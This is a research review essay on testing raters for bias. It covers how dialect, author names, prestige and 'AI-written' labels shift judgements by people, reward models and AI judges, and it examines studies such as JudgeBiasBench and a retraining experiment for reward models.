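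Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate the effects of race and dialect prestige. They gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both Nigerian varieties suggest a Black African speaker, but only the standard one has the prestige of formal education. The researchers measured how likely each model was to use positive or negative adjectives to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

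All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin generally did worst. Nigerian Standard English, a prestigious variety, did better than standard American English when the speaker was a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal, such as sharing a home. Prestige therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so the Nigerian results may not apply to how Nigerians write.

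### When a program writes the dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the quality of an edit can matter. The researchers tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used one set of rules to convert the grammar of the prompts and answers into African American English, and another to change the spelling to reflect its pronunciation.

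The reward models' accuracy, meaning how often they gave the better answer the higher score, fell by about 4 percentage points on the text converted to dialect. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a model scored a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN above an answer that gave out a PIN when the text was in standard English, but reversed that ranking when the request and answers were in dialect.

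A general penalty for dialect or odd-looking text can't easily explain this drop, because the rules converted both answers to dialect. If each lost the same number of points, the better one would still score higher. But unusual spelling may make it harder for a model to tell the answers apart, as typos can, so the loss of accuracy may not be specific to dialect.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the standard version higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

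The researchers then used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English that people had translated into standard English. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of the dialect. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine significantly preferred the dialect, and two showed no significant preference. The model with the largest preference for standard English on the machine-made pairs, 1.03, showed a preference of only 0.08 for it on the human-written pairs.

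One likely reason is that the machine-made dialect was unnatural. Speakers of African American English rated output from the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one converted answer, "upload" became "uploat", which a reader could easily take for a typo. A reward model that penalises strange spelling would score such an answer lower even if it had no bias against the dialect.

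Estimates from the program that measures dialect support this explanation. The average estimated probability of African American English in the better answers was 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 afterwards. In the human-written pairs, it was 0.19 for the standard versions and 0.39 for the dialect ones. The models' penalty was therefore larger where the measured difference in dialect was smaller.

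The two sets also differ in the direction of translation. The machine-made pairs were translated from standard English into the dialect, while most of the human-written pairs were translated the other way. If models rate translated text lower, they will seem biased against the dialect in the machine-made set and in favour of it in the human-written set. Averaged over the 17 models, the effect size is 0.68 in favour of standard English in the machine-made set and 0.07 in favour of the dialect in the human-written set. If translation lowered scores equally in both sets, the true preference for standard English would be halfway between these figures, at about 0.3. If human translation lowered scores less than the rule-based translation did, the true preference would be smaller.

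This calculation is only a rough guide because the sets differ in other ways. The first consists of answers to prompts, which reward models are designed to score, while the second is mostly tweets, which the researchers had to score with an empty prompt. The results may be mixed partly because the models respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar task. Mire and colleagues recommend collecting prompts and answers that dialect speakers have written in both varieties. A tester could also add a placebo edit that introduces as many odd spellings as the dialect version without imitating any dialect.

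Even a natural dialect version might deserve a lower score if the criterion is which answer is better. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that gives higher scores to a chatbot's answers in standard English may therefore match the preferences of some of the people it seems to be biased against.

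Unnatural edits don't explain all the evidence of bias against the dialect. Abdullah and Orji's African American English sentences were real tweets, from the same collection that supplied most of the human-written pairs in Mire and colleagues' study. People had translated the tweets into standard English, so a bias against translated text would have favoured the dialect. All ten models still associated the dialect with more negative adjectives. Abdullah and Orji's models judged the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, whereas Mire and colleagues' reward models scored the text. This difference may be why similar material produced a consistent penalty in the first study and mixed results in the second.

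## Does the apparent author change the rating of the same text?

Changing the author's name is the cleanest edit a tester can make because it leaves the text unchanged. In the dialect experiments, by contrast, it was often unclear whether a rewrite had changed more than the dialect.

In *Are Women Prejudiced Against Women?* (1968), Philip Goldberg asked female college students to evaluate articles attributed to either "John T. McKay" or "Joan T. McKay". The articles came from six fields, including law, city planning and dietetics. Half the students saw each article under the man's name and half under the woman's. According to the summary in *Goldberg Revisited*, they rated the articles more favourably under the man's name, even in fields that people then considered suitable for women.

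Later experiments with the same design gave inconsistent results. When *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* pooled them, the average difference between ratings of men and women was negligible. Names may still have mattered in particular fields, since a preference for men in one and for women in another would cancel out in the average. But the pooled result is a better guide to how raters typically behave than Goldberg's study, which people still often cite as evidence of bias against women.

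Comparing men's and women's real papers can't replace experiments that change only the apparent author, because the papers themselves may differ. *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* reports that men and women who submit to the journal *Science* tend to write about different topics, which can account for 13% of the gap in their acceptance rates.

### What else a name conveys

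If ratings change when only the author's name changes, the name caused the difference. But a name may suggest the author's age, social class or competence as well as gender or ethnicity, and the comparison doesn't show which of these affected the ratings.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés with white-sounding or Black-sounding names to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

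Employers might have taken some of the Black-sounding names as a sign of a poor background. To test this, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates to find the typical education of mothers of children with each first name. If employers were reacting to class, names more common among less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks, but the researchers found little relationship. They had also assigned addresses at random. If employers had been worried about the backgrounds of applicants with Black-sounding names, an address in a wealthier or better-educated neighbourhood might have helped those applicants more. Such addresses raised callbacks, but not significantly more for Black-sounding names. These checks make class a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out everything else a name might suggest.

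The researchers sent most employers four different résumés, two with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names. They assigned the names at random, so employers' preferences for particular résumés should have helped both groups equally often. But employers favoured the white-sounding names for 8.4% of the advertised jobs and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%. They treated the two groups equally for the other 88%, usually by calling nobody.

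### Can uncertainty create a gap?

In 1993, the economists Heckman and Siegelman argued that matched applications can produce a gap even if employers consider the two groups equally able on average and hold them to the same standard. Neumark (2012) explains this objection and proposes a solution in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

Suppose employers want applicants whose ability is above 70 on some scale, and applicants with a certain résumé have an average ability of about 60. Employers can't see everything that matters, so they also consider how much these applicants usually vary. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 8 in the other, about 16% of the first group and 11% of the second are above 70. If callback rates are proportional to these percentages, the first group is called back about 50% more often. With a stronger résumé, where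 average ability is 80, the figures are 84% and 89%, so the second group is called back more often.

In Neumark's model, the probability of a callback is

$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x + \gamma - c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where *x* is the ability the résumé suggests, *c* is the employer's standard, σ is the standard deviation of what the employer can't see, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Discrimination is represented by γ, which is zero for white applicants and negative for Black applicants if employers mark them down. If all the résumés are equally good, the experiment yields one callback rate per group, and a gap between the rates could come from either γ or σ.

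Neumark solves this by varying the quality of the résumés. An improvement in *x* has less effect when σ is large, so the tester can compare how much better qualifications help each group to estimate the ratio of the groups' standard deviations, and then estimate γ. This assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. The tester can partly check this assumption if the résumés vary in several qualifications, because their effects should all be weaker in one group by the same ratio.

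Bertrand and Mullainathan used better and worse résumés. The better ones raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. In Neumark's model, this suggests that employers expected more variation among Black applicants in qualities the résumés didn't show. Callback rates were far below 50%, so the typical résumé fell short of the standard, and more variation should have helped Black applicants. Correcting for it would make the estimated discrimination larger.

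That conclusion is tentative because the small gain for Black-sounding names was not statistically significant and is hard to measure precisely. Bertrand and Mullainathan also suggest that employers may pay less attention to the qualifications of applicants with Black-sounding names. If so, employers don't value qualifications equally in both groups, and Neumark's method would misclassify this as a difference in variation.

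The objection applies to pass-or-fail decisions. If raters give a score that rises steadily with the quality they expect, greater uncertainty doesn't change the average score. This is a good reason for testers to collect scores as well as verdicts. The objection also concerns why a gap exists, not whether the name caused it. If the criterion is whether a résumé meets the advertised requirements, the correct label is the same under either name, even if the employer is uncertain about everything else.

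### A Nobel laureate and an unknown author

*Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that experiments on authors' prestige are rare in peer review, partly because journals don't usually let authors submit the same paper to several places at once. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by sending one finance paper to many reviewers through a single journal, whose editor was one of the researchers.

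Two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written the paper together. Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, and Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the university's reputation couldn't explain any difference. The paper was not online, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

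The editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports. The researchers divided the people they invited into five groups:

| Name in the invitation | Name on the paper | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 110 |
| None | Smith | 102 |
| None | Inoua | 101 |
| Smith | Smith | 107 |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 |

Separating the invitation from the paper mattered because a name can affect who agrees to review. Of the people who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted after seeing Inoua's name were also more lenient than those who first saw it on the paper. As a result, reviewers who saw Inoua's name in both places did not make significantly different recommendations from reviewers who saw no name. A test that always named Inoua in both places could have missed the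 penalty for being unknown.

The main comparison therefore uses the three groups whose invitations named nobody:

| Recommendation | Smith's name | No name | Inoua's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 23% | 48% | 65% |
| Major revision | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| Minor revision | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Accept | 21% | 2% | 2% |

The paper got higher ratings with Smith's name on it than with no name, and lower ratings with Inoua's. Both differences were statistically significant, but the increase with Smith's name was larger than the decrease with Inoua's.

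Heckman and Siegelman's objection can't explain this result on its own. In the model above, changing the uncertainty moves a probability towards or away from 50%, but never past it. Reviewers recommended rejection well over half the time with Inoua's name and well under half the time with Smith's, so they must have expected different quality on average.

They also answered six questions about the paper on a five-point scale, such as whether its data supported its conclusions and whether its figures and tables were appropriate. Smith's name raised all six ratings. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises ratings of specific qualities. They consider favouritism unlikely because few reviewers would have known Smith personally, and the authors would not learn who wrote each report.

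The experiment doesn't show which recommendations were right. The reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject the paper, so about half of them were wrong whichever verdict it deserved. If it deserved rejection, 77% of those who saw Smith's name were wrong, and the average error rate of the two named groups was 56%. If it didn't, 65% of those who saw Inoua's name were wrong, and the average was 44%. Showing names therefore didn't necessarily increase the number of mistakes, but it made their direction predictable, which makes them harder to remove by adding reviewers. If an editor followed the majority of three independent reviewers, the paper would be rejected about 13% of the time under Smith's name and 72% of the time under Inoua's.

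Smith's record may be useful evidence about the paper's quality even though it doesn't affect the correct label. But Smith and Inoua wrote the paper together, so a reviewer who relied on one name had incomplete evidence about who was responsible for it.

With only one paper and two names, it is also hard to say how much of the effect was due to fame. "Vernon Smith" and "Sabiou Inoua" may suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and some reviewers may have reacted to that. Adding an unknown author with a name like Smith's would help separate the effect of fame from that of perceived ethnicity. The effect may also be smaller for a paper that nearly everybody considers excellent or hopeless, because the name has less room to change the rating.

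### Planting errors in a paper

Kanu Okike and colleagues tested whether famous names also make reviewers less likely to notice mistakes. They wrote a fake paper about communication and safety during surgery and planted five subtle errors. Reviewers for an orthopaedics journal received it either with no author names or with the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the famous names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who saw none.

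With 62 reviewers in the first group and 57 in the second, the 95% interval for this 19-point difference is about 4 to 34 points. Okike told Retraction Watch that the names also raised ratings by around 1 point on a ten-point scale (*Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016). The increase was statistically significant in seven of the eight categories, including the quality of the methods.

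The two groups found the same number of errors. The names may have changed reviewers' opinions without making them read less carefully. However, reviewers in both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average, so famous names could not have reduced the number much. Okike suggests that the reviewers may have concentrated on larger issues. Errors that about half of the reviewers would normally catch would make a better test.

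Okike and colleagues did not test an unknown author's name, so their experiment can't show whether fame raised the ratings or anonymity lowered them. The journal let authors choose whether to hide their names, so some reviewers may have wondered why these authors had hidden theirs. Huber and colleagues' results make this less likely to be the main explanation, because their reviewers rated the paper lower with an unknown author's name than with no name.

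### "Written by AI"

A tester can also label a text as written by a person or by an AI. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with answers to health questions, some written by human professionals and others by GPT-4o. They labelled answers of both kinds either "human-authored" or "AI-generated". Forty people without medical training each read 12 answers and rated how much they trusted them on a five-point scale. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

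| Who wrote the answer | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted answers labeled as human 0.13 points more on average than answers labeled as AI, but they trusted answers that GPT-4o had actually written 0.23 points more than those by professionals. The label effect is small, and the paper gives two different p-values for it, 0.01 in a table and below 0.001 in the text.

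Sun and colleagues also tested eight AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight gave the same answers higher trust scores when they were labeled as human-written, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

Trust is not an ideal criterion for an invariance test, because trust in an answer can reasonably depend on its source. Someone who can't check medical advice may want to know whether a qualified person stands behind it, though the human label didn't indicate that the writer was qualified. If raters were asked whether the answer is accurate, the label would be irrelevant by definition.

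Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, used a better criterion: whether the reasoning in a comment was logically sound. They showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either one label repeated on every comment or no labels at all. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI.

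Sound comments received similar ratings whatever the label, but fallacious ones did not:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People rated comments labelled as AI-written about the same as unlabelled ones. Labelling comments as human-written did change the ratings, and made them less accurate because bad arguments seemed better. Without the unlabelled group, the researchers might have concluded that people are prejudiced against AI.

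The experiment also tests sensitivity, since a fallacy should lower the rating. Sound comments averaged 3.84 across all groups, so a fallacy lowered ratings by about 1.4 points without a label and by only about 0.5 when the label said a person had written the comment.

The labels had little effect on the three AI judges in this experiment. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had favoured the human label in Sun and colleagues' test. The different criterion may explain the difference in results, because a model can judge whether an argument follows without considering who made it.

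### Why the effects of AI labels vary

Raters may interpret a label differently depending on what else they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which telling people that AI had written an Airbnb profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. This fits the two experiments above, since Sun and colleagues' participants saw both labels and trusted the AI label less, while Nahar and colleagues' participants saw one label throughout and treated the AI label much like no label. The two experiments also differed in subject and criterion, so this is only a plausible explanation. A tester could check it by showing some raters a single label and others a mixture.

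Labelling only some items may also affect how people rate the others. Warnings on some items can make the rest seem more credible, even when people know how the labels are assigned. Unlabelled items in a mixed set are therefore a poor baseline, and a separate group that sees no labels is better.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that most such experiments rely on what people report after reading. A label may change their judgement of the text, or only what they are willing to say about it. Some evidence suggests that labels affect how people read. Eye-tracking in Sun and colleagues' experiment showed that people looked at the answer itself more often when it was labelled as AI. Nahar and colleagues found that participants who saw either label that put the human first spent about 25 minutes on the comments, while the others spent 28. People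 may check a text less carefully when they think a person was mainly responsible for it.

A text may get a lower rating without losing influence. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made people rate texts about a policy as less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy, but had no statistically significant effect on their support for it. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, Gallegos and colleagues likewise found that AI labels did not make political messages less persuasive. The labels didn't significantly affect accuracy ratings either, even though 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The messages were deliberately factual and logical, which may have given readers less reason to doubt them.

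Some studies ask readers to guess who wrote a text instead of telling them. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants couldn't reliably tell how much AI had contributed to research abstracts, but they rated the ones they believed to be AI-generated as clearer and more comprehensive, and associated human writing with being engaging and concise. This is weaker evidence of bias than an effect of randomly assigned labels would be, because the ratings may have influenced the guesses. For example, a reader may guess that AI wrote an abstract because it seems unusually clear.

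## Do AI judges and reward models show the same shifts?

Developers usually check an AI judge or reward model by measuring how often it agrees with people. This is a poor check for bias because a model that learned from human ratings may have learned the raters' shared bias. A model that reproduced every label in the first section's table of confident and hesitant claims would agree with the raters completely, but at least 9% of its labels would be wrong.

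Agreement among models is weak evidence too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models, which found that the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

A shift in a model's ratings doesn't prove that people have the same bias, since the model could have learned it elsewhere. The best test is to give people and models the same matched pairs.

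### Five features, rated by people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used the RATE pairs described earlier and took the majority verdict of three people on each pair. The flattery questions all expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions concerned language-processing research, and the researchers judged those answers themselves because the task often needed expertise.

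They then tested four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) using two measures. For pair *i*, let *m* be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h* be the same for the human majority. Over *N* pairs,

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |m_i - h_i|.$$

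Skew is how often the model chooses the version with more of the feature, so 50% means no overall preference. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as people and still have 100% miscalibration, if both choose the flattering version half the time but never in the same pairs.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For three of the features, the paper gives figures for how often each side chose the version with more of the feature:

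| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about 90% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models also chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. They chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time.

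### What the disagreement rate includes

Some of the 39.4% would occur even if neither side were biased, because people disagree with one another. On length, the paper's agreement figures imply that all three raters chose the same version in only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, about what guessing would produce. A second panel of three would probably have reached a different majority on many of these pairs. The study doesn't report how often that would happen, so there is no human figure to compare with 39.4%.

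The overall preferences also affect the disagreement rate. If a model chooses a feature with probability *p* and people independently choose it with probability *r*, they disagree with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*). That gives 19% for lists and 49% for jargon, while the actual rates were 12.6% and over 50%. The low rate for lists is therefore mostly because both the models and people prefer lists. On jargon, the reward models agreed with people no more often than independent choices would have.

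The comparison on length is also uneven because people saw both versions together, which makes padding easy to notice, while the reward models scored each version separately. The models may therefore share the bias that Goldberg and colleagues found in people who saw only one version of a review. The AI judges are a fairer comparison because they also saw both versions, and length was one of the two features where they differed most from people.

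### Did the models enlarge a human bias?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn small imbalances in their training data into strong preferences. They examined 2,500 pairs from the collection used to train all four models. An answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in its pair structured as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one containing jargon.

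The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but most of the labels in the collection came from models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled it:

| Source of the preference label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

In 6,709 of the pairs counted as human preferences, the preference followed from a rule that a harmful request should get a refusal and a harmless one should get an answer. People rated the helpfulness of the answers in only 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the total. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, but unless its make-up was very different, the 65.5% mostly reflects the preferences of another reward model.

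The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the matched pairs also doesn't show that the models strengthened the preference for lists, because a fixed preference has more effect when answers are closer in quality. Suppose a rater gives lists a fixed bonus and otherwise chooses the better answer. If the quality differences between answers follow a bell curve and the bonus is 0.4 times their standard deviation, lists win 65.5% of the time. The differences should be much smaller in matched pairs, and if they are a third as large, the same bonus makes lists win 88% of the time. People chose the lists about as often as the models did, which also suggests that the models hadn't strengthened the preference.

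The models favoured length, jargon and vagueness more than people did. Across the five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. People leaned slightly against the features on average, so the models' preference for them wasn't an exaggeration of what people wanted in those pairs. The models could still have learned this preference from patterns in their training data, but showing that would require training similar models on data without those patterns.

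### Are people the right standard?

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat a model as ideal if it always agrees with the human majority. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) similarly argues that judges meant to match people should be corrected relative to human preferences. Removing a preference that people and models share would make the models less like people.

This makes sense when the criterion depends on what people want. If general readers find jargon unhelpful, a model that doesn't score it lower fails to reflect their preference. But if the criterion is accuracy, and the jargon hasn't changed the answer's meaning, raters should have no overall preference. The reward models, at 47.5%, came closer to that than people did, at 20.9%.

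Using people as the standard also hides any bias they share with models. People and reward models both showed their strongest preference for lists, yet lists had the lowest disagreement rate of the five features. If raters had been judging accuracy and lists had swayed them just as much, the models would still have scored best on lists by this measure.

Some of the edits also change the rating an answer should get. A vague answer to a technical question is usually worse than a specific one, so those pairs are closer to a sensitivity test, which the reward models failed. Agreeing that modern art is lazy changes an answer's content as well as its tone. The appendix also prints an instruction to remove agreeable language in place of the one to remove lists. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, some of the plain versions may have kept their lists.

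### The retraining result

To reduce the models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500–1,000 such pairs per feature to teach them to prefer the answer without it. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in ordinary examples.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's halved, from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But the improvement was uneven:

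| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly distinguishable from chance. During retraining, the feature was always in the losing answer, so the models learned to penalise it rather than ignore it. That helped where the models had favoured a feature more than people did, which was not the case for lists or flattery.

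GPT-4o used the same rewriting instructions for the training and test pairs, so the models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon or vagueness. The benefit could therefore be smaller for answers from other sources.

### When the worse answer looks better

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to test whether superficial features can make a judge abandon a correct choice. They started with 500 pairs for each of 12 possible biases, using pairs in which people had already preferred one answer. For features of style, a language model added the feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They measured the effect on 18 judges, seven of them reward models, as

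$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{choices that changed from right to wrong}}{\text{choices that were right before the edit}}.$$

These are the rates for four of the judges:

| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
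| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% |

The third model, also one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models, was much more sensitive to formatting than to flattery here, which fits their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also used in both studies, but it resisted flattery here, while the three AI judges in the other study usually chose the flattering answer. The difference between the answer pairs can explain this, because a slight preference for flattery can decide between two otherwise equal answers but rarely outweighs a real difference in quality.

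The bias sensitivity rate counts changes from right to wrong but not from wrong to right, so it overstates the bias of the better judges. Across all 12 tests, Claude changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 in 4,504. Its accuracy therefore fell by about 2 percentage points, although its overall bias sensitivity rate was 10.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 choices from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points. Ordinary instability could explain much of Claude's apparent bias, but it could not explain most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

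The reward models did especially badly on the tests of gender and race, with rates of 15–55%. These tests added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer. The results don't establish a bias against any group, because any irrelevant opening sentence might lower an answer's score and the benchmark has no neutral sentence for comparison.

Filtering the pairs could also have hidden some bias. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the edited pairs and kept only those where it still chose the answer that people had originally preferred, which removed 209 of the 500 length pairs. In some of the removed pairs, the edit may have made the better answer worse, but in others length may have misled Gemini itself, and those are the pairs most likely to mislead similar judges. People didn't rate the edited pairs, so JudgeBiasBench can't show whether people would have made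 the same mistakes.

### An audit that found almost no preference for length

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges across nine providers. They found almost no preference for wordiness and recommend that people who check judges stop emphasizing this bias when judges compare two answers under standard instructions.

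The paper tested for length bias using 2,391 existing comparisons from MT-Bench, without editing any answers. It calculated the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. But if the longer answers happen to contain more mistakes, a judge that favors longer answers can still show a correlation near zero.

The researchers suggest that newer models have become less sensitive to length. JudgeBiasBench also found that stronger models are less affected by it, but the audit included older models too. One of them, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a correlation of 0.003. GPT-4o was also one of the three AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, where length was among the features on which the judges differed most from people. Differences between newer and older models can't explain why the same model's results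 differ between the two studies.

The audit's figures are also hard to reconcile with other results on the same test. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and formatting, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The judges in the audit agreed with about 83% of the human votes that weren't ties. If the judges and the predictor were related only through their agreement with the human votes, they would agree with each other about 61% of the time, a correlation of about 0.23. Length is only one surface feature, but the audit's correlation of almost exactly zero is still surprising.

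The correlations are also unusually close to zero. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02, positive or negative. All 21 reported values are positive, and the largest is 0.0103. This could be partly because judges that make similar choices share some of the chance error, and the table may leave out minus signs. The calculation still needs checking before anyone relies on it.

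The labels used to score a judge can also make its bias look harmless. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer in RewardBench is right 59.7% of the time, apparently because the benchmark's designers tried to stop length from predicting the right answer. A judge that favours long answers would lose accuracy there, but could gain accuracy on MT-Bench if the human voters also favoured length.

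Norman and colleagues warn against generalising their result because they used one set of instructions and switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning. Their test of answer order is more convincing because it is a true invariance test. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position should choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so its preference was not the result of random variation.

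### Shared and separate shifts

People and models both prefer text with a human author's name on it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau, each retelling the same incident on a bus in a different style. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage, then asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and others saw the labels swapped.

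| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the share choosing the AI passage by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. If one passage in each pair was the better match, at least 7% of people's choices between labelled passages were wrong, and at least 17% of the models' were. Random or careless answers shrink the measured shift, so people may give the label more weight than 13.7 points suggests.

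The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame could have contributed to the shift. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models, but not on people, with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar shift. They suggest that models absorbed the bias during training, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show where it came from.

The preference for lists also appears in people and reward models. Many models favor longer text, as do people who see a single version, but people who compared two versions side by side usually preferred the shorter one. A confident tone makes people more likely to believe an answer, and it misled GPT-3.5 Turbo much more often than newer judges. However, none of these studies tested people and models on the same edits of tone, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared. The evidence on dialect is similarly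 indirect.

Other shifts appear mainly in models. The prompted judges favoured flattery when people didn't. Xu and colleagues found that added notes and citation markers lowered the scores AI judges gave but didn't noticeably change those from human raters. Extra spaces and blank lines may be another example. In Dev and colleagues' small tests, these usually affected AI judges more than paraphrasing did, but there were no human raters for comparison.

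Some biases affect people much more than models, such as the effect of human-author labels on ratings of fallacies in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Replacing the human raters with the three AI judges would have removed most of the bias in that task.

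## What can be done once a bias is found?

Once a tester has shown that confident wording raises accuracy ratings, they can change what raters see, change what raters do, or correct the results afterwards. Each remedy depends on something the invariance test didn't establish.

### Changing how people rate

The simplest remedy is to hide the feature. Journals can remove authors' names, and a program can strip out bold text and headings. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) removed signatures and formatting from answers before a reward model scored them, but it had no equivalent step for length, since every answer has a length. The nearest substitute is to compare only answers of similar length.

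Hiding a feature from raters guarantees that it can't affect their ratings, as long as nothing else in the item gives it away. But raters may need the feature. A recipe without its numbered steps, for example, may be harder to follow. Ratings can also still be wrong even when they no longer depend on the feature. In the Nobel laureate experiment, reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject the paper.

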